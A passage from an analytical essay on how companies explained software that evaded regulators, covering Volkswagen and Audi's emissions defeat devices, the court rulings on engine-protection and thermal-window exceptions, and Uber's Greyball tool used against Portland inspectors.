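In about July 2012 they gave that explanation to the head of engine development and, separately, to a supervisor responsible for quality management and product safety, using a document that illustrated how the software worked. Volkswagen admitted to the US Department of Justice that both men understood what the software was for and that each told the engineers to destroy the document. Quality management had an innocent reason to ask about broken parts, and the supervisor might never have heard of the software before the engineers explained it.

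The engineers solved the problem by starting the cars in "street mode" and switching to dyno mode only when the software recognised an American emissions test. To make recognition more reliable, they activated a feature called "steering wheel angle recognition". Some employees objected to this extension of the software and asked for a decision from higher up. The manager who had heard the explanation as head of engine development approved the extension in about April 2013. Volkswagen then put the feature into new cars, and later into older ones through updates during maintenance.

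"Steering wheel angle recognition" is a more accurate name than "acoustic function", since the feature did measure the angle of the steering wheel, but it leaves out the reason for the measurement. A technician who knew only the name might have guessed that the feature was related to stability control or parking.

### What customers and regulators heard

Liang admitted to the US Department of Justice that he knew his colleagues were deceiving customers when they presented the 2014 update as an improvement to the cars. Early in 2015 Volkswagen issued a voluntary recall, which employees described as a "fix" for the difference between laboratory and road emissions. The recall lowered NOx on the road in some cars but left in place the software that caused the difference, so regulators who measured an improvement might have wrongly concluded that Volkswagen had found the cause.

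Some of the people who passed on these explanations may have believed them. Volkswagen admitted that its employees "caused others to tell" customers and regulators that the update was an improvement, but not that those others knew otherwise. A mechanic who installed the update or a dealer who recommended it had little reason to doubt the manufacturer's instructions.

After the West Virginia road tests in 2014, Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software from regulators while appearing to cooperate. Engineers who were preparing answers for the regulators briefed the quality supervisor on 28 April 2014, and their presentation covered the fines per car that Volkswagen might face if regulators found the software. In August 2015 two supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the California Air Resources Board that would keep the software hidden. One employee ignored his instructions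 at that meeting and told the board that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road.

On 3 September 2015 the head of engine development admitted to the regulators that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device. According to Volkswagen's statement, he gave the false impression that he had not known about it before. He had discussed the emissions problem by email in May 2014 and asked a colleague to treat it confidentially.

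The statement does not list noise among the reasons employees gave to regulators. It would have been a poor excuse, at least in the United States, because an employee who called the software an acoustic function would have had to admit that it existed and that Volkswagen had not declared it. When Audi had to explain its own acoustic function to the KBA, it relied on engine protection, which the law recognises as a reason.

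### Whom the name could have misled

In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts were open to appeal. German law punishes fraud only when it is intentional, so the court must have found that these four were not deceived about the software. The convictions are stronger evidence about individuals than Volkswagen's plea agreement, in which the company agreed to facts about unnamed supervisors who were not parties to it.

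The admissions and verdicts show that the name did not fool the people who made the decisions, namely the engineers who specified and tested the software and the managers they briefed in 2006, 2007 and 2012. It is less clear whether the name misled Bosch's programmers. Whoever wrote the comparison between distance and time must have wondered what it had to do with noise. But the carmaker could disable any profile through its settings, so a programmer could have understood the code without knowing which cars would use it.

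The name was most likely to mislead people who saw it without the logic behind it. Someone at Bosch who maintained the urea dosing would have found the acoustic condition among many other inputs, with its definition thousands of pages into a manual. Nothing in the name would have prompted them to look up the definition. If the owners' allegations are right, developers kept the function out of the American documentation, so the staff who compiled documents for the American regulators may never have seen the name.

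For employees of the three companies who knew the software's purpose, the name was mainly a convenient way to refer to it in specifications, manuals and emails without stating that purpose each time. The owners' lawyers called it a "code name", which suggests more careful secrecy than the staff practised. The staff had inherited the name from Audi, and the engineer who wrote to his colleagues in May 2006 used it one sentence away from "cycle-beating". These documents don't show whether a milder name also made it easier to go along with the work.

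The surviving documents may also make the harmless name look more common than it was. As Volkswagen prepared to confess in 2015, some of its employees destroyed files about American emissions and asked people at IAV to do the same. Volkswagen recovered large portions of the deleted documents but not all of them, according to the New York lawsuit that Fortune reported. People who delete files to protect themselves start with the incriminating ones, so the missing documents are probably more explicit than the surviving ones.

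## Engine protection as the explanation given to regulators and courts

An engineer at Volkswagen or Bosch could write "acoustic function" in a specification without having to defend the name, but a carmaker justifying the same software to a regulator needs a reason that the law accepts, of which there are very few. The emissions rules make an allowance for protecting an engine from damage but not for making it quieter, so Audi and other carmakers described functions that raised their cars' emissions as engine protection.

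### The ban on defeat devices and its exceptions

The United States and the EU both prohibit defeat devices and define them in nearly the same way. Under the US regulations, a defeat device is a design element that senses something such as temperature or speed and makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The definition excludes devices needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, devices that do no more than starting the engine requires, and devices that operate in conditions the official test substantially includes.

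EU Regulation 715/2007 defines defeat devices in Article 3(10) and bans them in Article 5(2). Mr Justice Waksman quoted both provisions in his 2020 High Court judgment. Article 5(2)(a) allows a device if the carmaker can show that it is needed both to protect the engine against damage or accident and for the car to run safely. The other two exceptions match the American ones for starting and for test conditions.

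Although Audi's original problem was a diesel that clattered when it started, its software didn't qualify for the exception for starting. That exception covers only devices that stop working once the engine is running, and Audi's software determined how the engine ran for about twenty minutes or, if the starting conditions didn't match, for the whole drive, so the remaining exception Audi could claim was engine protection.

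The scope of this exception depends on what counts as damage. Exhaust gas recirculation wears some parts out sooner, so if ordinary wear counts, a carmaker can justify cutting recirculation in almost any conditions. If damage means only a sudden failure that endangers people on the road, the exception covers very little of what carmakers have claimed under it.

### Audi's four arguments

The KBA commissioned its expert assessment of Audi's acoustic function in May 2017 and received it by the end of June. The expert worked from Audi's correspondence and presentations and the KBA's measurements of two cars, and did not test an engine himself. The affected cars dated from 2004 to 2008, so most were older than the 2007 regulation Audi cited, but the earlier EU rules had a very similar ban.

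Audi told the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt that the function's activation conditions were physical quantities unrelated to any emissions test. The expert found the temperature window, 18 to 33 °C, strikingly close to the 20 to 30 °C that the test prescribes. He thought the air-pressure condition, at least 930 millibars, hardly restricted anything, and printed a year of Munich readings that never came near that limit. Those readings, all above about 990 millibars, look like the sea-level values that weather services publish. Munich is some 520 metres up, where the real pressure is about 60 millibars lower, so on a stormy day it would come quite close to Audi's limit. His point still holds, but by a much smaller margin than his chart suggests.

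Audi also argued that its revolution counter followed an "energy integral", a running total of the work the engine had done. This is a reasonable measure for a function that depends on engine temperature, because an engine warms up as it works. The expert answered that a programmer can calculate the energy for the whole test in advance, as with the number of revolutions, and store the figure in the control unit, which can then detect the end of the test when the running total reaches that figure.

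This shows that the counter could time the test, but not that Audi set it for that purpose. The case for test recognition is strong because the function both started only at the temperatures of a test laboratory and stopped at about the time a test ends. The expert concluded that it was a form of test recognition.

In the KBA's measurements, the Touareg passed the test only with the function on. Most of the difference in NOx came late in the test. The expert explained that NOx forms slowly while an engine is still cold.

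Audi then had to show that its engines needed the function. Its first argument concerned a new ceramic glow plug, the part that heats the cylinder so that a cold diesel will ignite. The new plug let drivers start the engine without waiting, but it had mechanical problems. The expert noted that, by Audi's own account, these problems had appeared during development and the start of production. Audi could have delayed the launch, at considerable cost, or gone back to the proven steel plug. If a part that was not ready for sale counted as a reason for engine protection, he wrote, carmakers could excuse any development problem.

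Audi also cited a ticking noise from its piezo injectors, which dose fuel more often and more precisely than older magnetic ones. He gave much the same answer, that Audi could have used the older injectors or taken longer to develop the new ones. The noise argument was the only one of the four that matched the name "acoustic function", but it fits the legal exception worst, since ticking annoys the driver and doesn't obviously harm the engine.

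The third argument was that too much recirculated exhaust makes combustion unstable. The expert agreed that this is a well-known effect. Audi could instead have cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, but he acknowledged that the technology of the time had its own problems. He also thought Audi could perhaps have accepted a slightly rougher engine. He was prepared to accept engine protection "conditionally" on this point, but in the summary at the end of his report he rejects Audi's protection arguments as a whole and doesn't mention the concession.

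Even the argument he partly accepted is a poor explanation for the function. Combustion is generally less stable in a cold engine, so a function that protected against instability would recirculate less exhaust when the engine was cold and more once it was warm. Audi's software recirculated more after a start at 22 °C and less when the engine was already hot at the start.

Audi's last argument was fouling, the build-up of sticky deposits in the parts that carry recirculated exhaust. Audi and other carmakers had told the German government's commission of inquiry that fouling forced them to reduce recirculation at low temperatures. Audi contradicted this by using fouling to justify the acoustic function's reduction of recirculation above 33 °C. The expert added that if Audi's cars reduced recirculation both in the cold and outside the acoustic window, they would almost always run with raised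 NOx emissions on the road.

The two temperatures are not quite comparable, because the acoustic window applied to the engine's fluids at start-up, while the earlier argument concerned the air. But this difference doesn't support Audi's explanation. Deposits form most readily on cold surfaces, so an engine that starts hot needs less protection from them.

The expert thought Audi stayed within the law where a car met the limit without the function, as the A8 did, but that the function was a prohibited defeat device where a car did not, as with the Touareg. The legal definition, however, depends on whether a device makes the emission controls less effective, not on whether the car meets the limit, and the A8's controls were less effective with the function off. The expert also recommended checking whether Audi had advertised especially low NOx figures that the cars reached only with the function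 on.

### The "warm-up function"

Audi's later three-litre diesels had a function that heated the engine quickly after a start, which lowers NOx. In January 2018 the KBA announced that it had found unlawful defeat devices in Euro 6 models such as the A6 and Q7, because this function came on almost exclusively in the test cycle. "Warm-up function" is a more honest name than "acoustic function", since the function did warm the engine and help clean the exhaust while it was on, but the name doesn't show that drivers hardly ever got the benefit. Engine protection is also a poor explanation for this kind of software, because anyone offering it would have to explain why an engine needs protection from a quick warm-up on the road but not in a laboratory.

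### Comfort, wear and sudden damage

Volkswagen did not use engine protection to defend its four-cylinder cars in the English case of 2020. It reserved the right to rely on the exceptions in Article 5(2) later, but had not claimed that any of them applied. It had agreed that its engineers optimised the road setting for comfort. Of the qualities this covered, only reliable cleaning of the particulate filter related to preserving a part. Article 5(2) has no exception for comfort. Waksman ruled that the software was a defeat device, as the KBA had told Volkswagen in letters in late 2015.

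In case C-693/18, decided on 17 December 2020, the EU Court of Justice considered whether preventing engine wear could justify a defeat device. Paris prosecutors were investigating a carmaker, "Company X", whose engines recirculated more exhaust during approval tests than on the road. Recirculating less exhaust reduces clogging and slows ageing, so the company could argue that its software protected the engine. The court rejected this because every engine clogs and ages in normal use, and an exception that covered normal use would make the ban on defeat devices meaningless. It held that only an immediate risk of sudden damage, serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving, could justify a defeat device.

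This made it much less important whether an explanation was true. A carmaker could prove that its software protected the engine and still lose, because the software only prevented gradual wear.

### Thermal windows

The court's strict reading mattered most for software that used a *thermal window*, a range of outside temperatures in which the engine recirculates exhaust fully. Outside that range, the control unit reduces or stops recirculation. Many carmakers used such software and did not regard it as cheating.

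The physical reason is that recirculated exhaust can foul the parts it passes through, because it carries soot, unburnt fuel and water vapour. Many engines cool the exhaust before it goes back into the cylinders, and in cold weather the fuel and water condense on the walls of the cooler and the valve, where soot sticks to them. The deposits can narrow the passages or jam the valve.

Volkswagen's software update for its four-cylinder diesels had a thermal window. The update removed the setting that made the car behave differently in regulatory tests, but it still reduced exhaust gas recirculation in the cold and at altitude. According to dpa-AFX's *Klage gegen Abschalteinrichtungen bei Diesel-Autos* (2025), the update contained seven functions that affected emissions, of which the thermal window was the best known. The KBA approved the update for the Golf Plus in June 2016.

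On 14 July 2022 the EU court ruled on three Austrian cases about cars with this kind of software. Recirculation was fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court held that the software was a defeat device, because Europeans ordinarily drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. A carmaker could justify it only if it was strictly necessary to prevent an immediate and dangerous failure, and only if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the car. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that had to operate for most of the year. The average temperature in Germany is about 10 °C, so software that reduces recirculation below 15 °C can hardly meet that condition.

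In a second ruling, on 8 November 2022, the court held that environmental associations must be able to challenge the approval of such software in national courts. Deutsche Umwelthilfe had brought the case in Schleswig to challenge the KBA's approval of the Golf Plus update.

Volkswagen (2023) told its dealers in a letter that, under the new rulings, a thermal window could be unlawful even if it served to protect the engine and the approval authority had examined and approved it under the rules as then understood. The letter summarizes the company's position fairly and is largely right on the law. The thermal window differs from the acoustic function because Volkswagen hid the acoustic function's effect from officials, whereas the KBA examined the update before approving it. Even if the KBA was legally wrong to approve it, that does not make the engine-protection explanation a cover story.

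### The Schleswig appeal

In February 2023, the administrative court in Schleswig annulled the KBA's approval of the Golf Plus update (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht, 2023). It found three of the seven functions unlawful, including the thermal window, and saw no concrete danger to the safe operation of the engine. In January 2024, the court reached a similar result for 62 more Volkswagen, Audi and Seat models (AFP, *German Court Rules Against VW's 'Dieselgate' Software Fix*, 2024).

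The KBA and Volkswagen appealed, and the higher administrative court in Schleswig began hearing the case on 24 September 2025. According to dpa-AFX, they argued that the thermal window averted immediate risks to the engine that were serious enough to create a concrete danger on the road. This argument closely followed the EU court's test and, if accepted, would make the window lawful even by the standards of 2022.

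The court dismissed both appeals on 25 September. It held that the update contained two unlawful defeat devices, one fewer than the lower court had found, and that the KBA had to immediately ask Volkswagen to take suitable measures to make the cars lawful. Dr. Stoll & Sauer, a law firm that represents car owners, warns in its press release *OVG-Urteil erhöht Stilllegungsrisiko im Abgasskandal* that the authorities may take cars off the road because there is no market-ready way to make them lawful.

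The firm wants clients, so it has reason to stress the danger. But if it is right that there is no remedy, that is awkward for both sides, and it resembles the carmakers' claim that nothing else would have worked. The EU court's condition, however, refers to the solutions that existed when the authority approved the car, and a carmaker designing an engine has many more choices than a workshop has with a finished one.

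### The best case for the manufacturers

Thomas Koch, a German professor of combustion engines, thinks the Schleswig judges were wrong. In Auto-Medienportal's *Motorenexperte hofft auf Revision*, he argued that an engine has to respond to cold air and low air pressure for physical reasons, and that lawmakers knew of and accepted these functions. He hoped Germany's Federal Administrative Court would allow a further appeal.

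Good evidence supports the physical part of his argument. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) described how the engines in the English cases worked, using an account that the two sides had largely agreed on. Every sample car that relied only on the usual high-pressure recirculation had a bypass around the exhaust cooler, partly to limit deposits and condensation. Engineers would not have added the bypass if the problem had been invented for regulators.

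The legislative part also has some support. A 2008 EU regulation, which Waksman quoted in his judgment, required carmakers to tell the approval authority how their exhaust recirculation worked at low temperatures and how this affected emissions. It also exempted diesels from the low-temperature emissions test. The lawmakers evidently knew that recirculation might work differently in the cold, but requiring carmakers to describe it does not show that they approved of whatever was disclosed.

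Carmakers can also point out that recirculation reduces fuel economy and increases carbon dioxide, soot and other pollutants. The preamble to the 2007 regulation refers to lowering NOx without giving up the diesel's advantage in fuel consumption. An engineer who cuts recirculation in the cold may therefore be balancing several aims that the lawmakers shared.

The weak point of this case is the wide range of temperatures that the windows excluded. Fouling worsens gradually as the air gets colder, so it explains some reduction in exhaust recirculation in frost much better than a reduction on a spring morning at 14 °C. Some carmakers also had an alternative. Low-pressure recirculation takes exhaust from after the particulate filter, where it is cleaner and causes less sooting, and Renault and Nissan already fitted it to Euro 5 cars. But according to Cockerill, high-pressure recirculation is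 more suitable while the engine warms up, so the alternative is least useful when a cold engine most needs one. The dispute over whether "no other technical solution" existed depends largely on such details, and courts have to rely on engineers to settle them.

### The English claims against other carmakers

In England, about 1.6 million owners sued many carmakers over diesel cars built roughly between 2012 and 2018. The courts chose the claims against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan as lead cases. Cockerill tried them from October 2025 and gave judgment on 10 July 2026. The owners alleged about 40 devices but did not claim that any was the same as Volkswagen's. They said about seven recognised the test. The rest, including the thermal windows, made the emission controls work well in the test and less well elsewhere.

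The owners read Article 3(10) as requiring emission controls to work on the road more or less as they did in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C, with exceptions only for engine start-up or where both the engine and safe driving were in danger. Cockerill observed that this would make even a tiny, momentary reduction in recirculation at −10 °C unlawful, and that nearly every diesel of the period would probably have had a prohibited device. Some manufacturers argued that the ban covered only true cheating. Others wanted so much leeway to balance one pollutant against another that, she thought, they could have done almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

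She adopted the narrower definition, under which a defeat device must sense something about the test or its boundary and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better in the test than outside it. *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's official summary, adds that there must be an intention to make the controls behave differently when the car senses a test. The owners had to show more than that a function made the controls less effective on the road.

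Under the EU court's reading, a thermal window is a defeat device, and its maker has to justify it under the engine-protection exception. Cockerill's reading is that a window that responds to the cold to protect the engine may not be a defeat device, in which case the maker doesn't need the exception. A carmaker's explanation for its software therefore matters much more in England, because it bears on the software's purpose, and the temptation to invent one is greater.

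Cockerill held that the manufacturer has to prove that the exception applies, and that a risk to the engine counts only if it is immediate and creates a specific hazard when someone drives the car. The EU court takes the same view. It issued its decision on wear two weeks before the Brexit transition period ended, and English courts still have to follow decisions from before that date.

She declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, one of the thermal-window rulings of July 2022. According to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), she concluded that the ruling rested on a factual error by the Austrian court that had referred the case, and that its legal reasoning had material flaws. The law firm expects English and EU law to diverge significantly as a result.

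Almost all of the allegations failed. Brick Court Chambers' *Vorsprung durch quantum* (2026) counts one prohibited device out of ten alleged against Mercedes, one out of six against Peugeot-Citroën, and none at Ford, Renault or Nissan. The Mercedes device lowered the engine coolant's target temperature. A cooler engine emits less NOx, so the device reduced emissions in the test by the opposite means from Audi's warm-up function. Mercedes had removed it with an update in December 2015. The Peugeot-Citroën device was a "split-injection" strategy in some Euro 5 cars.

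Under a broader definition, Cockerill would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, though most allegations would still have failed. She took normal driving conditions to mean those that drivers commonly and regularly meet, and some functions operated only outside them. In other cases the owners had not proved that the function made the emission controls less effective. Both findings depend on measurement, and she thought no method for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. We can learn little about why a carmaker chose a setting from an allegation that failed on these grounds.

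Leigh Day, a law firm that represented some of the owners, said the court had found that other manufacturers used "VW-style" defeat devices despite their denials. That description is defensible for the two devices Cockerill held unlawful, because her definition requires a defeat device to respond to the test, but nobody had claimed that those two worked like Volkswagen's. The firm had better support for saying that Britain might become the only significant place in Europe where carmakers could sell cars with many of the other devices.

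The owners sought permission to appeal and asked the court to postpone the compensation trial listed for 26 October 2026. All the lead manufacturers except Mercedes and Renault supported the postponement, according to the High Court's *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others* (2026). In August the court refused to halt the claims against Mercedes.

### Declaring emission strategies in advance

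Most of these disputes began years after an authority had approved the car, often knowing little about its software. The EU's approval paperwork had a line for exhaust gas recirculation, where the carmaker stated only whether the car had it, "yes/no". The 2008 regulation required more information about low temperatures, but a carmaker that wrote a short or vague description ran little risk, since an authority generally had to approve a car that passed the test.

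The European Commission tightened the rules with Regulation 2016/646. The regulation distinguishes a base emission strategy, which runs across the engine's normal range of speeds and loads, from an auxiliary emission strategy, which replaces or modifies the base strategy for a specific purpose in response to particular conditions. A thermal window is an auxiliary strategy. Since May 2016 a carmaker applying for approval has had to describe every auxiliary strategy, including the settings it changes and the conditions in which it operates, and justify any use of the engine-protection exception.

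American carmakers had long had a similar duty to declare auxiliary devices. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to declare at least eight in its diesels, while it was still investigating whether any of them was a defeat device. Failing to declare a device was itself a violation, whatever purpose Fiat Chrysler might later give for it, so the EPA did not have to prove what the device was for.

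A declaration also commits a carmaker to an explanation at a particular date. If Audi had been required to describe its acoustic function in 2004, it would have had to choose between glow plugs, noise, combustion and fouling, and the KBA could have asked why a fouling problem should begin above 33 °C. Without that requirement, Audi could put its reasons together after the function was discovered. A duty to declare doesn't stop a carmaker from giving a false reason in advance, but it lets an engineer at the authority test the reason while the carmaker can still change the car.

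German courts have given carmakers a further reason to describe their devices fully, since an authority cannot have approved what nobody described to it. In *Anspruch des Erwerbers eines Dieselfahrzeugs mit Fahrkurvenerkennung auf Ersatz des Differenzschadens* (2023), which concerned a car that recognised the test's driving curve, the judges held that official approval could excuse a manufacturer only if it covered the unlawful device in all the details that matter under Article 5(2), including its combination with other devices. The EU court went further in August 2025, in case C-666/23 against Volkswagen, and held that a manufacturer could not escape liability to buyers merely because the authority had approved the device.

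The public still doesn't see the declarations, because the 2016 regulation keeps the detailed package strictly confidential between the carmaker and the authority. This is reasonable, since the package describes the engine's control strategy and competitors would like to read it, but it means only the authority's staff can compare the carmaker's stated reason with the software. Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked for the KBA's recall and approval notices on more than 120 models involved in the diesel scandal, and Mercedes sued to prevent their release. The administrative court in Schleswig, which had ruled in 2018 that the public was entitled to see such approval documents, dismissed the suit.

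## Uber's Greyball, a fraud-prevention tool used on city inspectors

Carmakers had to fit their explanations into the few exceptions that emissions law allows. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had more freedom because it appealed to its own terms of service. From about 2014 it ran a programme against people who broke those terms. One of the programme's tools, Greyball, secretly kept such people from getting rides. In Portland, Oregon, nearly everyone Uber tagged with Greyball was a government official.

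Most of what the public knows about Greyball comes from The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), which relied on four current and former employees and the documents they provided. Uber's lawyers later wrote that the company did not recognise the newspaper's description of the software, according to ITPro's *Uber faces criminal investigation over 'Greyball' tool* (2017). But Uber admitted using Greyball on officials in Portland.

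### What a tagged rider saw

Uber's staff could tag an account with a short piece of code made up of the word "Greyball" and a string of numbers. Uber could then show the account holder a false version of the app, with a map of "ghost cars" that matched no real vehicles, or show that no cars were available. If a driver picked up a tagged official by accident, Uber sometimes phoned and told the driver to end the ride.

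Drivers do cancel and cars do run out, so none of this would look strange once, but it kept happening to Portland's inspectors. Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) quotes an affidavit from a city official who booked four Uber rides within half an hour outside a concert hall on the evening of 5 December 2014. Each time, the driver cancelled. The inspectors could tell that Uber was avoiding them, according to Willamette Week's *Portland Launches Investigation of Uber for Evading Regulators* (2017), but they did not learn how until March 2017. An inspector couldn't tell from the phone alone whether a real driver had cancelled or there had never been one.

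Software companies often show different users different versions of an app. Five days after the New York Times article, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, described Greyball in *An update on “greyballing”* (2017) as a technology that hides the standard view of the app from an individual rider and shows that rider another one. He said its uses included letting employees test new features, running marketing promotions, preventing fraud, protecting drivers from physical harm, and deterring riders who broke the terms of service.

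These uses have little in common apart from the mechanism. An employee who tests a feature knows that the app looks different, and a rider who sees a promotion loses nothing by it. According to the Portland Mercury, Uber's lawyer gave the example of redrawing the app's cars to match a city's sports teams. But the tool works against fraud or violence only if its target doesn't know about it. A thief with a stolen card who gets a plain refusal can open another account, while a thief who sees an empty map may conclude that the city is short of drivers. Uber therefore had a respectable reason to deceive some riders. The same deception was equally useful against inspectors, because an inspector who knew of the block could have borrowed another phone.

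This makes Greyball a dual-purpose function, and an outsider would have learned less from its code than from Volkswagen's distance curves. Greyball needed only a tag and an alternative display, and Uber's staff decided whom to tag. To learn what the tool was for in a particular city, an investigator needed the list of tagged accounts and the instructions staff had followed.

### How Uber recognised officials

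Greyball was part of a programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service". According to current and former employees cited in Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017), VTOS used payment card, device, location and other data to predict whether a ride request was legitimate.

When Uber moved into a new city, it appointed a general manager, whose tasks included spotting enforcement officers. According to The New York Times, employees had a dozen or so signs to go by. Uber drew a boundary on its digital map around government offices and watched for people who often opened and closed the app there, which staff called "eyeballing". Staff also checked whether a rider's payment card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Officials planning a large undercover operation sometimes bought dozens of phones to create separate accounts, so Uber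 employees went to local electronics shops and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models. If the signs were inconclusive, employees searched social media.

Some of these methods overlap with honest fraud detection, since dozens of new accounts on cheap phones would worry any company that takes card payments. But a card from a police credit union is, if anything, a sign that the holder is not a thief, and spending time near city hall doesn't indicate whether someone will pay the fare or attack the driver. These signs show where somebody works, so a police officer who wanted a lift home would have matched them as well as one working undercover. As with the temperature window in Audi's acoustic function, the conditions fit the hidden purpose much better than the stated one.

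The employees who exposed Greyball told the newspaper that Uber's engineers did not build it for use on officials. They said the practices grew partly out of measures to protect drivers in countries such as France, India and Kenya, where taxi companies and workers had attacked them. There, Greyball first scrambled the positions of Uber's cars so that competitors couldn't find them. The engineers then realized that the same methods would work on law enforcement. They wrote a "playbook" of tactics and gave it to general managers in more than a dozen countries. Uber used the methods in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in Australia, China and South Korea.

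This account of the tool's origin is credible because it comes from people who were accusing Uber and had no reason to flatter it. Portland's mayor and the commissioner in charge of transport left it out of their letter to Uber's chief executive on 15 March 2017, which is included with the City of Portland's *Instructions for Production of Documents and Response to Requests for Information*. Citing the newspaper, they wrote that Uber had created Greyball "with the purpose of evading regulators". The newspaper had reported that Uber created it for another purpose and later used it on regulators. Uber's explanation was therefore true of the tool's origin, though that doesn't excuse what happened in Portland.

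If the programme began in 2014, as the article suggests, Uber used it only for innocent purposes for less than a year, because it was using Greyball on officials in Portland by that December.

### How officials became violators of the terms

Uber defended the programme on the day the article appeared. It said VTOS denied rides to users who were violating its terms of service, including people who wanted to harm drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt its business, and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings' meant to entrap drivers".

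Uber could arguably count an undercover inspector among such users. The inspector opens an account under a pretext, perhaps one of several on phones bought for the purpose, and requests a ride in order to penalise the driver. A company may reasonably say that its app is for people who want to go somewhere, and businesses can generally turn customers away. If Uber had told the inspectors in writing that it was closing their accounts, it would have had quite a strong contractual argument, although the city would then have had one more reason to act against it.

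But Uber's statement does not describe the people the company tagged in Portland, where 16 of the 17 tagged accounts belonged to officials. In the statement, Uber accused "opponents", presumably taxi companies and their allies, and mentioned officials only as people those opponents colluded with. The inspectors were enforcing the city's own taxi rules and did not need an opponent to send them.

Uber told Fortune that the programme denied rides to "fraudulent users", in a statement that Vanian (2017), *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*, printed in full. The New York Times quoted the same sentence without "fraudulent". An inspector deceives the driver about the reason for the trip, but fraud usually means deceiving people to get something from them, and the inspector gets only evidence. Posing as a passenger is also an ordinary way to check taxis. After Portland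 licensed Uber, the city's officers tested conventional taxis by booking rides through the dispatcher and then asking the drivers for papers.

"Entrap" is also a loaded word. In American law, entrapment means that officials induce someone to commit an offence they were not already disposed to commit. Uber's drivers were already offering rides to anyone with the app, and an inspector who requested one gave the driver no more encouragement than any other customer did.

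The biggest problem with Uber's explanation is that Uber wrote the terms of service. A rule against misusing a service assumes that the company may lawfully provide it, and the inspectors were investigating because Portland had said Uber could not. By treating their work as a breach of contract, Uber put its own rules above the law, as if a restaurant could keep out a health inspector by having guests agree not to look in the kitchen.

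The programme's name, "violation of terms of service", made this step easy to miss. Audi's label had at least referred to something the software did. Uber's label made a violator of anyone whom staff put into the programme, and nobody had to say which term the person had violated. The Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates taxis there, worked out that Uber was blocking its inspectors, and in a settlement of December 2016 Uber had to restore the accounts. The settlement's wording similarly reversed the roles of company and regulator. According to Krisher (2017), in *Feds probe Uber's use of fake app to stymie city inspectors*, it referred to accounts blocked as a result of Uber's "enforcement activities".

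Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune, thought the system might have gone further than Uber's terms of service suggested, because it searched riders' card details and social media profiles for signs of a job in law enforcement.

### Portland in December 2014

Uber began operating in Portland on 5 December 2014 without permits. The city ordered it to stop and sued in state court. Uber had the case moved to federal court the next day, and the city then asked a federal judge to halt the service. Mayor Charlie Hales said the main concern was public health and safety, and that fairness was another, according to *US city of Portland sues Uber* (2014). Uber agreed to stop at 11:59 p.m. on 21 December. In April 2015 the city let it return for a trial period under temporary rules.

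The city looked into Greyball only after the newspaper exposed it. The Portland Bureau of Transportation, which regulates taxis and ride-hailing companies, published its audit on 28 April 2017. In a letter of 21 April, Uber's lawyer Thomas Perrelli had told the bureau that the company used Greyball in Portland from 5 to 19 December 2014. In those two weeks Uber tagged 17 accounts and denied 29 ride requests. Uber removed the tags on 24 April 2015, the first day of the trial period.

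Perrelli wrote that Uber had used the tool "exceedingly sparingly" in Portland. Twenty-nine requests is a small number for a ride-hailing company, but a city has few inspectors, and a tool for evading them only has to affect their requests. Volkswagen's test mode could have been called sparing in the same sense, since cars spend very little time in laboratories. One evening in late 2014, an inspector, Erich England, went out with a camera running to catch Uber's drivers and did not catch any.

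Uber's records show that only three of the 17 tagged riders requested a ride and were denied one. The Portland Mercury noticed, in the letters attached to the audit, that 26 of the 29 requests came from a single account. The other 14 tagged riders apparently never tried to book a car in those two weeks. A sting begins with a ride request, so Uber is very unlikely to have tagged them for running one. It seems to have tagged them because of who they were, in case they tried to book a ride.

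The timing of the tagging supports this. According to Uber's own dates, it was using Greyball against officials on the day it launched in the city. If Uber had been reacting to misuse of its app, it would have needed at least a few days of misuse first. It must have identified some of the officials before its first ride there or within hours of it.

The removal of the tags is harder to interpret. They stayed in place for four months after Uber had left the city, although they had no use there while the service was suspended. Uber removed them on the day its service became legal, when the city's new rules also expressly prohibited companies from blocking officials. That can count in Uber's favour, since it obeyed the explicit rule as soon as there was one. It also shows that the tags had nothing to do with fraud or danger to drivers, because if the 16 officials had been fraudsters in December,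 they would still have been fraudsters when Uber got its permit in April.

The city's rule of 2015 shows as well that officials already suspected blocking two years before they knew the name of the tool.

### What the city could establish

For December 2014, the audit relies heavily on information from Uber. The bureau began regular inspections and started receiving monthly trip data only in April 2015, so the number and dates of tagged accounts and the number of denied rides all come from the company's lawyers. The inspectors' own experience is consistent with these figures but can't show whether Uber tagged more than 17 accounts. The audit also doesn't independently confirm how Greyball worked, because the bureau took its description from the New York Times.

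For the period after April 2015, the bureau had a sensible way to check for tagging with its own data. Its officers inspect ride-hailing cars in the city by booking a ride through the app, and at the airport by walking up to drivers in the waiting area. A company that had tagged the officers could send its most experienced and careful drivers to the city inspections but could not influence the airport ones. If drivers did much better in the city than at the airport, the company was probably steering inspectors to chosen drivers.

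The bureau found no marked difference between the two groups in how often drivers failed or what they failed on, and little difference in the drivers' ages or time with the company. The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017) reported that 639 Uber drivers had broken at least one requirement, most often because they had no proof of insurance or no valid business licence. If Uber had been sending inspectors its best drivers, fewer would have failed.

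This comparison lacked Uber drivers' passenger ratings at the time of the inspection, perhaps the most direct measure of a "good" driver. The city had also asked for these ratings. Lyft, Uber's main competitor, supplied its own, but Uber said it did not keep historical records of them.

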